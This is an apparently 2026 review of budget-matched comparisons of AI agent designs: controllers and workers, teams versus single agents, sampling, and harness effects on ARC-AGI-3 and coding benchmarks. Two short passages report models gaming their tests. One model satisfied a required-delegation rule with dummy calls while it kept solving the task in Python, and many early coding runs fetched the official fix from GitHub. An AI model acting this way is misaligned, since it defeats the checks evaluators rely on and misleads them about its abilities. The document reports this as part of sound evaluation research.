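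The prompts probably contributed to this, because the Evaluate prompt for ProgramBench discourages stopping. It tells the controller to ask, while budget remains, "would one more worker dispatch add more than nothing?" and to continue if the answer is yes. The prompt for direct control only tells the model to finish when the implementation is ready. Continuing is sensible in this test because unused calls are worth nothing, but someone who pays for every call would want to stop much earlier.

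Dahal and colleagues argue that early stopping isn't the whole explanation, and the results for Claude Opus 4.8 support them. Under direct control on ProgramBench, its calls doubled from 376 to 768 as the cap rose, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3% and was highest at the middle cap. Giving the direct controller the same stopping rule would still be worthwhile, because it would separate persistence from the quality of each decision.

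Staged control can also do worse than direct control. At 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with staged control and 62.7% with direct control, and GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with staged control. Deliberation used up part of a small budget and left too few calls to benefit from it, as the theory of metareasoning would predict. A tester who stopped at 400 calls would have concluded that staged control was useless or harmful.

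Extra deliberation can worsen results even with an ample budget. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, staged control did worse than direct control. Based on a sample of the runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that further checking sometimes led the controller to abandon a correct answer.

### Finding a right answer and submitting it

As with SELF-POT's lost programs, the success rate is coverage times selection. A system with 90% coverage and 80% selection succeeds 72% of the time, and so does one with 80% coverage and 90% selection. The first would improve most by choosing better among its answers, and the second by generating better ones.

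Dahal and colleagues could measure this on the three benchmarks where they graded the intermediate answers. Staged control raised coverage in most cases, including by 20 points on the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that gain is expected, because staged control produced about twice as many candidates in that case. But it also reused earlier work more, with about ten times as many links from one worker's result to another's task, although direct control could have made the same links.

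Selection improved less consistently. The researchers compared each submission with a random pick from the candidates at the end of the run's longest chain of work. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, staged control beat the random pick by 11 points and direct control beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini, the two kinds of control were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly ahead with Gemini.

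The controller was often better than the workers at judging their work. On Gemini's proofs, a worker's confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time (ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%). The controller's verdicts in the Assess stage did so 88% of the time. Gemini played both roles, so here it judged proofs much better when reviewing them in a separate call than when it had just written them. The difference was smaller with the other two models.

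### What the matched comparison leaves open

Systems that make equal numbers of calls can use different numbers of tokens. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, direct control's history grew to more than a million characters, while the staged controller's summary had thousands or tens of thousands. Each of direct control's decisions may therefore have used more tokens, but staged control made more calls. Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time, so their results don't show which system uses less of either.

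Staged control also differs from direct control in having the four stages, the short summary, a searchable memory and longer instructions. Its ProgramBench prompt includes instructions to keep lists of features that are broken, unverified or not yet built, which is useful for that task with or without stages. A direct controller with the same summary and lists might do nearly as well. The experiment shows that the whole package helps at these budgets, but testing the stages themselves would require removing one component at a time.

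### A delegator that did the work in Python

Dahal and colleagues also compared their agent with a recursive language model, a design that *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced for very long texts. The text is stored in a variable in a Python workspace, and the model writes code that splits it and sends the pieces to other model calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pattern as splitting, querying and combining, and reports that GPT-5-mini used this way outperformed plain GPT-5 on difficult long-text benchmarks.

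The design lets the controller read less than its workers. In the version that *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses, the controller sees at most about 20,000 characters of output from each block of code, while a worker can read about 500,000. This gives the controller a strong reason to delegate reading, but it can still use Python to solve the problem.

On the reasoning benchmarks, the model often wrote programs that solved the task instead of dividing it among workers. This spoiled the comparison, because the other agents couldn't run code on those benchmarks and because the budget counted only model calls, not Python computation.

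Dahal and colleagues first required every block of code to call another model. The model met this requirement with dummy calls and kept solving the task in Python. They then restricted the workspace so that the model could store and slice text, join strings and call other models, but couldn't use arithmetic, loops or function definitions. A checker rejected forbidden code before it ran. Opus 4.8 still kept trying to compute on LongCoT-mini, so for that case alone they report the score with full Python, 64.3%.

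The recursive model scored below direct control in all nine comparisons. Eight of these used the restricted workspace, so they are weak evidence about the original design. Without loops, the model can't write a short program that sends each of 200 passages to a worker, and has to write out every request instead. The restriction therefore made delegation harder as well as stopping the computation that didn't count toward the budget. A fairer test would give every agent the same interpreter, or keep the full workspace and count the computing done in it.

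## Does a team of agents beat one agent on the same total budget?

In the test by Ruan and colleagues, a team made up of a controller and workers answered far more questions correctly than a single agent running the same model. But the single agent could have tried each question eleven times for the price of the team's answer, so the scores don't show whether the team did better because it divided the work or because it did more work.

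It's easy to underestimate how much more a team uses. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses the tokens of

**KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r**

separate answers, where *r* is the model's own text as a share of all the tokens in one separate answer, prompt included. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls. If *r* is 0.2, they use the tokens of 23 separate answers, because each agent also reads what the other four wrote.

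A majority vote among separate answers is a fairer comparison for debate than a single answer. *PACE* reanalyses results from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. A majority vote among the answers those five agents gave before reading each other's reached 74.7%. The debate therefore did better than a single answer, but it scored about 3 points lower than the vote and used more tokens.

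The two budgets don't have to match exactly. To show that communication helped, a tester needs a baseline without communication that used at least as much as the team. A baseline that used no more than the team is enough to show that communication didn't help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer, but 53 of those leads disappeared against a baseline that could sample several answers, though most of the 53 had been within noise to begin with. Across all the sampled or budget-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. That average probably makes teams look worse than they usually are, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

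### The same cap on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens. The researchers tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions, from FRAMES and MuSiQue, required chaining several facts together, and the models had no tools.

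In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The other teams split the question into independent subtasks, give workers different roles, hold a debate, or have a judge choose among separate answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and both collections.

| Cap (thinking tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge |
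|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every token cap except the smallest. Its lead nearly vanished at 10,000 tokens, but it used far fewer tokens than the teams did. On FRAMES, Qwen scored 26.3% both alone, using 1,307 thinking tokens, and as a team with a judge, using 5,571.

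The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence that teamwork helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the sequential team's advantage, and Google treats the thinking limit as a guide that the model may exceed. Under the 100-token cap, the reported thinking tokens were about 300 for the sequential team and 84 for the single agent.

Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more serious exception. It beat the single agent on MuSiQue at every cap, scoring 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. But its reported count of thinking tokens there was three times the single agent's. The single agent also reached 45.5% when prompted to weigh several interpretations before answering, so most of the gap could be closed without a second agent.

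### A report that leaves out a fact

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that workers write from *C*. Then

**I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)**

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises.

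Suppose a contract charges $500 for each day a delivery is late, but the first three days are free. A worker reads the contract and reports only that the charge is $500 a day, so the controller calculates $2,500 for a delivery that is five days late. The correct charge is $1,000. An agent that reads the contract itself can always get the charge right, but if half of all such contracts include the free days and the reports never mention them, the controller can't be right more than half the time, however much reasoning it does.

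Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured an extreme case of this loss with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The team debated and chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. All five agents mentioned all of their own facts in only 6% of cases. Agents using a newer model would probably share more of them.

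The theorem concerns information, not computation, so it doesn't settle which system is better at equal tokens. A chain of thought contains no new information about the answer either, since the model writes it from the question, yet it often raises scores a lot. A team might likewise make better use of its computation than one agent. The theorem also assumes that the single agent can read everything the workers can learn. If only the workers can search the web or run tests, they may bring in new information.

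### Does one agent use everything it can read?

The single agent's guarantee also depends on it using its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by damaging Qwen's reasoning just before it answered. With 30% of the tokens replaced at random, the single agent still beat the sequential team by 24.3% to 21.7%, but with 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. This kind of damage is rare in practice, where agents more often have to search a long history.

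In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) tested that more realistic case. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, update the balance of a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction added about 400 tokens, and some referred to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the model had to find the amount. The single agent kept its whole history. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next.

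The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. The team did better at every length tested:

| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right (%) | Team, final balance right (%) | Tokens written, single agent | Tokens written, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 | 2,873 | 4,797 |
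| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The team wrote twice as much as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in its notes. On the longest ledgers, both wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger and the team read 0.2 million. If the budget includes tokens read, the team won on the longest ledgers with about a tenth of the single agent's budget.

Handing over more often keeps each agent's context short but gives more chances to lose a fact. Measure loss by the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. Let *h* be the loss from one handover, *k* the tokens added per step, and λ the extra loss from each token of context. If each agent handles *m* steps, the avoidable loss per step is roughly

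**h/m + λkm/2**

This is smallest when *m* is √(2h/(λk)). With Anchan and Sen's measurements, that is about five transactions per agent, although their estimate of *h* is very uncertain.

A single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its history every five transactions would get the same benefit. Results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggest that this matters in practice. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 5* lists the model's scores on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, as 60.6 for a single agent, 74.9 for a single agent with software that managed its context, and 78.4 for a team. Managing the context was enough to gain 14.3 of the team's 17.8 extra points.

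A long context doesn't always make a model worse at solving problems. When Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems, the model's error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6%. But with the longest text, a quarter of the responses left out the answer line required by the instructions at the top. A strict grader would have counted these responses as failures, although nearly all of them contained the right number.

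*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing (2026)* reports that successful runs usually stayed under 20,000 tokens and that success was lower with longer contexts. But harder bugs also take more tokens to fix, so this correlation is weak evidence that context length caused the failures.

### Two dollars per problem

A budget can also pay for several independent attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three ways to spend up to $2 on each of 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The first repeated a single model call, starting afresh each time. The second gave the whole $2 to one agent that could run and debug its code. The third started three such agents with about 67 cents each.

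Repeated calls solved more problems than either alternative at every spending level, for every model tested and in all three difficulty divisions. They also solved more when Dong and Shigida allowed up to 50 calls per problem and compared the methods by calls instead of dollars, so the price of long contexts doesn't fully explain their advantage. Agents often kept working on an inefficient algorithm or made small changes to an approach that had already failed.

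To compare methods with different prices, Dong and Shigida use

**−ln(1 − p) / c**

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is its cost. Suppose that a call costs 5 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent costs 50 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. Ten calls cost as much as one agent run, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The formula gives 7.1 per dollar for the calls and 3.2 for the agent.

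This assumes that attempts at a problem succeed independently and that something can recognise a correct solution. The Codeforces judge did so here, so the experiment measured coverage and did not test selection. Repeated calls also don't help on a problem that a single call never solves. The three agents never exchanged anything, so their result compares many short attempts with a few long ones and is not evidence about teamwork. The experiment used one agent harness and included 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3, so newer agents might do better.

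Long runs have an advantage on some tasks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested agents that write programs with computer-checked proofs of correctness. A controller that could start new workers or resume old ones solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks and used fewer tokens, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest ones.

### Gains that extra spending doesn't explain

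The best evidence for teams at a similar budget comes from tasks that divide naturally. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which a model had to analyse several investors' transactions using long price tables. An expert designed a team with separate agents for each investor and a fixed program to coordinate them. GPT-5 scored 57.0 at a cost of $478 with a vote among its answers, and 96.5 at a cost of $555 with the team. The 16% increase in cost is very unlikely to explain a gain of almost 40 points.

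The expert deserves part of the credit, though, because their design already divided the task well. Teams designed by software gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much as the vote. Even with the expert's design, GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, so dividing the work probably doesn't help a model that can't do the parts.

The evidence on general questions is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, accuracy reached 68.7% with voting, 70.0% with debate and 71.4% with a mixture of agents, in which several calls answer the question and later calls combine their answers.

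The difference between voting and debate is only 13 questions. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared the best setting of each method on the same questions, which favours methods with more settings to try. In *PACE*, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite result on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, where its mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting with the same number of tokens. The larger model may be better at combining answers.

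### Separate limits for controllers and workers

Developers often limit each agent instead of the whole team. Morph's *Kimi K2.5* lists limits of 15 steps for the controller and 100 for each worker for the model's BrowseComp result, so ten workers could take 1,000 steps in total. The research system *ArcticSwarm (2026)* limits its controller to 1,200 turns and each worker to 200, with at most 16 workers per run. Its controller can assign tasks, wait, read a shared message board and write the report, but the workers have to do the research.

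Turns and steps vary in size as much as tool calls do, so limits on them don't show how much directing each controller does. *SwarmBench (2026)* counts step limits, the number of agents, elapsed time and money as possible parts of a team's budget. If a tester reports only the step limit, readers can't tell how much the team spent in total.

Limits can also change during a run. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let the controller set each worker's budget and let a worker pause to ask for more steps, other tools or a different assignment. They report 9.1% higher task success on average than with the strongest alternative, and a better trade-off between cost and performance. Because workers could also ask for other tools or assignments, the gain can't be attributed to flexible budgets alone.

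Saving time is a good reason to use a team even when it does more work. *Kimi K2.5 (2026)*, the model's technical report, says that its team finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The developers also use a measure of steps that reflects this goal. For each stage of a run, Kimi adds the controller's steps to those of the slowest worker:

**critical steps = Σ (controller's steps + slowest worker's steps)**

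If the controller takes 2 steps and three workers take 10, 20 and 30, the stage has 32 critical steps but 62 steps in total. Adding ten more workers that take 30 steps each leaves the critical steps at 32 and raises the total to 362. The number of critical steps is useful for predicting how long someone will wait, but not how much compute the run will use.

### Equal in what?

The right comparison depends on why someone wants to know whether the team is better.

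| Held equal | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Does dividing the work make better use of the model's computation? | Counting only thinking or output leaves out what agents reread |
| Money | Which system gives better results for the price? | The answer can change with prices or with cheaper models as workers |
| Elapsed time | Which system does better by a deadline? | A team can use many times as many tokens in the same time |
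| Nothing | Which system scored higher as its developers ran it? | The higher score may come entirely from more computation |

A tester can answer more than one of these questions by recording every resource in the same runs. *Do More Agents Help? (2026)* does part of this. It gives six team designs and a single agent the same tools and scoring, and reports token use along with accuracy. For Kimi K2.5, the team's 3.5-point lead over a single agent with managed context doesn't show which would score higher with equal tokens. Someone with a deadline might prefer a team that finished sooner, even if the scores were the same.

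## How much of a score belongs to the harness?

Kimi K2.5 gained 14.3 points on BrowseComp when software managed its context, although the model was the same and still worked alone. In 2026, a larger gain of this kind started a dispute about whether scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small puzzle games, measure models or the software around them.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Every game in it uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules the player had to discover in earlier ones.

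Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares an agent with these people level by level:

**level score = (h / a)²**

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took, and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. An agent that takes twice *h* actions gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human number, so a level it finishes on the last allowed action is worth 4%.

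Later levels count for more:

**game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)**

*S*₁ is the score for the first level, and so on. An unfinished level scores zero. Suppose a game has five levels and an agent finishes three. It scores 6/15, or 40%, if it needs as many actions as people do, and 10% if it needs twice as many.

Two caps limit the reward for playing faster than people. The ratio *h*/*a* counts as at most 1.15, and a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. (The paper's text puts the highest level score at 115%, but its equation squares the cap, which gives 132%. This affects only how far one fast level can make up for a slow one.)

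Only actions that affect the game count toward the budget. Reasoning and tool calls don't, so an agent could think for an hour, or try a thousand moves in a simulator it has written, before pressing one key. The agent therefore has a tighter budget for acting than for preparing to act. Forgetting what a key does is a handicap, because the agent may have to use another action to find out.

### From 13.3% to 38.3%

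At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8%, which puzzled its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI published its explanation on July 29, 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, but the official harness discarded it after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures.

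OpenAI's engineers changed both settings. They kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages they used compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

The gain is far too large to dismiss, but the post gives a score only for the two changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

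The 38.3% also isn't comparable with the official scores. Sol earned it on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, while ARC Prize tests models through their providers' services on 55 semi-private games. Another 55 private games are for a competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's score with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the semi-private games.

Scores on the public games can't be reliably converted into scores on the semi-private ones. The foundation's paper says the public games are easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says they are harder. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better, but results from one model aren't enough to show which is right.

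### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own methods for managing context. For Astra, those methods are retained reasoning and compaction.

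| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard, cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter, cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are Astra's scores at its best setting in each harness. With the same setting in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little, but the gaps between harnesses are too large to be due to chance.

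If "none" really switches off Astra's private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain in the bottom row, yet it still raised the score by 61.5 points. Much of the adapter's advantage may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of the game. In the Standard harness, Astra may have done better with no reasoning than with low effort because, without private reasoning, it has to reason in its visible reply, which it can carry forward. That is a guess, and with only one run per setting, the low-effort score may just have been unlucky.

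The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished in less than a third of the time. But Astra solved only 167 of the 480 cases (80 games at six settings) in both, and those were probably the easier ones.

Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run. A strict cap would have stopped both harnesses early, and the Standard harness would have completed a smaller part of its run.

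### Memory, strategy and tools

A harness that keeps the model's own reasoning doesn't give it any new ideas about the game. Other harnesses add a strategy that people wrote, or tools that do part of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much these additions can change a score:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 13.3 | OpenAI |
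| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 | OpenAI |
| Schema | 95.4 | Zeng and colleagues |

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe their harness, Schema, as a way to make models work like physicists. The model decides what the objects in the grid are, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program against everything it has seen. It then plans inside the program, much as the tree search did with the simulators that Gemini wrote for Connect Four. Trying out a move in the program uses no game actions, so the harness uses planning that doesn't count against the score to make better use of the limited actions that do.

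The 95.4% reflects selective reruns as well as that method. Sol first played every game at its second-highest reasoning effort. When it scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran that game at maximum effort and kept the better result. An agent playing for the first time wouldn't have the scores they used to decide which games to repeat. *Schema* (2026), the paper on the system, covers only the 25 public games (183 levels), which anyone can study while designing a harness. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

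The foundation had also tested whether a harness that works on some games works on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then ran those harnesses on the rest. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% with no harness to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with and without the harness. So the model could read the grid and play well when it had a suitable strategy, but the strategy seems to have suited only some of the games.

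Human design can greatly improve the score of even a smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system Frieder built for the ARC-AGI-3 competition on an open-weight model, which ran for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. Its agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and keep files of what they have confirmed or ruled out. The system reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design, inference and training choices working together. A score like that measures the whole system, and its designer deserves much of the credit.

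Harnesses that add strategy can also make the model think more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested one that prompts an agent to stop and report a difficulty before it continues. Agents with this harness used more tokens than the plain agent in every comparison on ARC-AGI-3, and harnesses that scored higher generally cost more. The extra thinking may have caused the gains, but an agent that reaches more levels also has more to think about. Retained reasoning lowered the cost, so more thinking can't explain OpenAI's result.

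### What ARC Prize, Chollet and OpenAI think should count

In March, the foundation wanted official scores to come from models with no special harness and no tools. It argued that a person can walk into its testing centre and play without preparation, so a general intelligence should be able to do the same. If a model used a harness built for the benchmark, its score would partly reflect the skill of the harness's designers. The foundation expected good general ideas to end up inside the models anyway, as when chain-of-thought prompting led to OpenAI's o1.

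OpenAI argues that every test measures settings along with the model, and recommends the settings it uses in its own products. It trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. The Decoder also reports a complaint that ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Claude's interface already had. If so, the two companies' models weren't tested equally even in the shared harness.

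Chollet replied that whether a feature counts should depend on what it was made for. General settings that any customer can use should count, but a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, should not. Chollet accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

The comparison with people supports Chollet's distinction. Human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning is closer to their position than one that loses it. The testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize therefore attributes results with such tools to the model and its tools together. Astra also played in a harness with such tools, called PRO-LONG. For a maze game, it wrote separate programs for finding its way, fighting and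 predicting where patrols would go.

However, outsiders can't read the reasoning that a provider's own adapter preserves. The foundation's paper acknowledges a similar limit even for plain models, which might use tools behind the provider's interface without testers knowing.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest ones for three developers' models:

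| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With adapters, Astra and Gemini are almost level at the top of the scale. In the Standard harness they are 20.5 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 10.9. These wider gaps are a practical reason to keep the Standard harness, much as AISI keeps a token cap that it knows is too low for the best models. The Standard harness partly measures how well a model decides what to write down for itself, which is a useful skill. The adapter score is a better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

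### Why no fixed share belongs to the harness

OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage had also compared them.

The increase of 92.1 points can be split by changing the model first and the harness second:

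**99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2**

By this calculation, the harness contributed 37.2 points. Changing the harness first is equally reasonable, but it requires knowing Sol's score with an adapter on the semi-private games. Suppose the adapter would have tripled the score there, as it nearly did on the public games, to about 23%. The harness would then have contributed 15 points and the model 77. The total is the same, but the harness's contribution is less than half as large.

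Both calculations are correct. Better memory helped Astra more than Sol because Astra could do more with what it remembered. TNW's title claims too much, since Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness. A tester can still say how much a harness adds to a particular model's score on a particular set of tasks, as long as the scores being compared come from that same set.

### Coding agents in different harnesses

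Results with coding agents suggest that harnesses matter much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a study from Shandong University, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on 492 software repair tasks. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and little else. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic summaries of the history. Liu and Han blocked the agents' internet access because 71% of early runs by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

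They also did something that most comparisons leave out, which was to run the same model in the same harness again. On the 45 hardest tasks, they counted how often the outcome changed between two runs:

| Two runs with | Outcomes that changed (median, %) |
|---|---|
| The same model and harness | 13 |
| The same model in a different harness | 13 |
| A different model in the same harness | 26 |

Switching the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, and the agents edited nearly the same files in either case. On the larger set of 447 tasks, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though, of the harnesses, Claude Code sends the model the most text and mini-SWE-agent the least.

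A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have looked like a real effect if it had been the only run. Forty-five tasks are too few to compare two harnesses on one model, because even a true difference of 13 points would show up only about half the time.

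Some pairs of model and harness did differ. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This cut short 34 of its runs, and 33 of them failed. Nobody could have predicted from this result that OpenCode would lead mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in two runs each.

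Costs differed more than scores, but again only for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable improvement. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs differed by less than 10%. The harness with the shortest instructions wasn't always the cheapest. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends 800, but DeepSeek V4 Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent.

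### Forty times the tokens?

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had reported an even larger difference in July. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was hard to attribute to chance. But one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

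That ratio is probably much too high. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's count comes to about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 a turn, compared with about 26,000 a turn for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent sends more than 750 tokens of instructions with every step, and an agent also has to reread its history. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single field but added up new and cached tokens for the others. Goose's figure almost certainly leaves out most of what the model reread, though they consider the ratio robust.

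The finding about how runs fail doesn't depend on token counts. With both models, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore need different kinds of supervision.

Other recent comparisons also mostly found small differences in accuracy between harnesses. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a Berkeley study of seven models in which the choice of harness changed pass rates by only a few points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three harnesses on 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the harnesses' scores differed by at most 1.7 points. For a third model, Inkling, the harness Pi scored 5.8 and 7.5 points below the other two.

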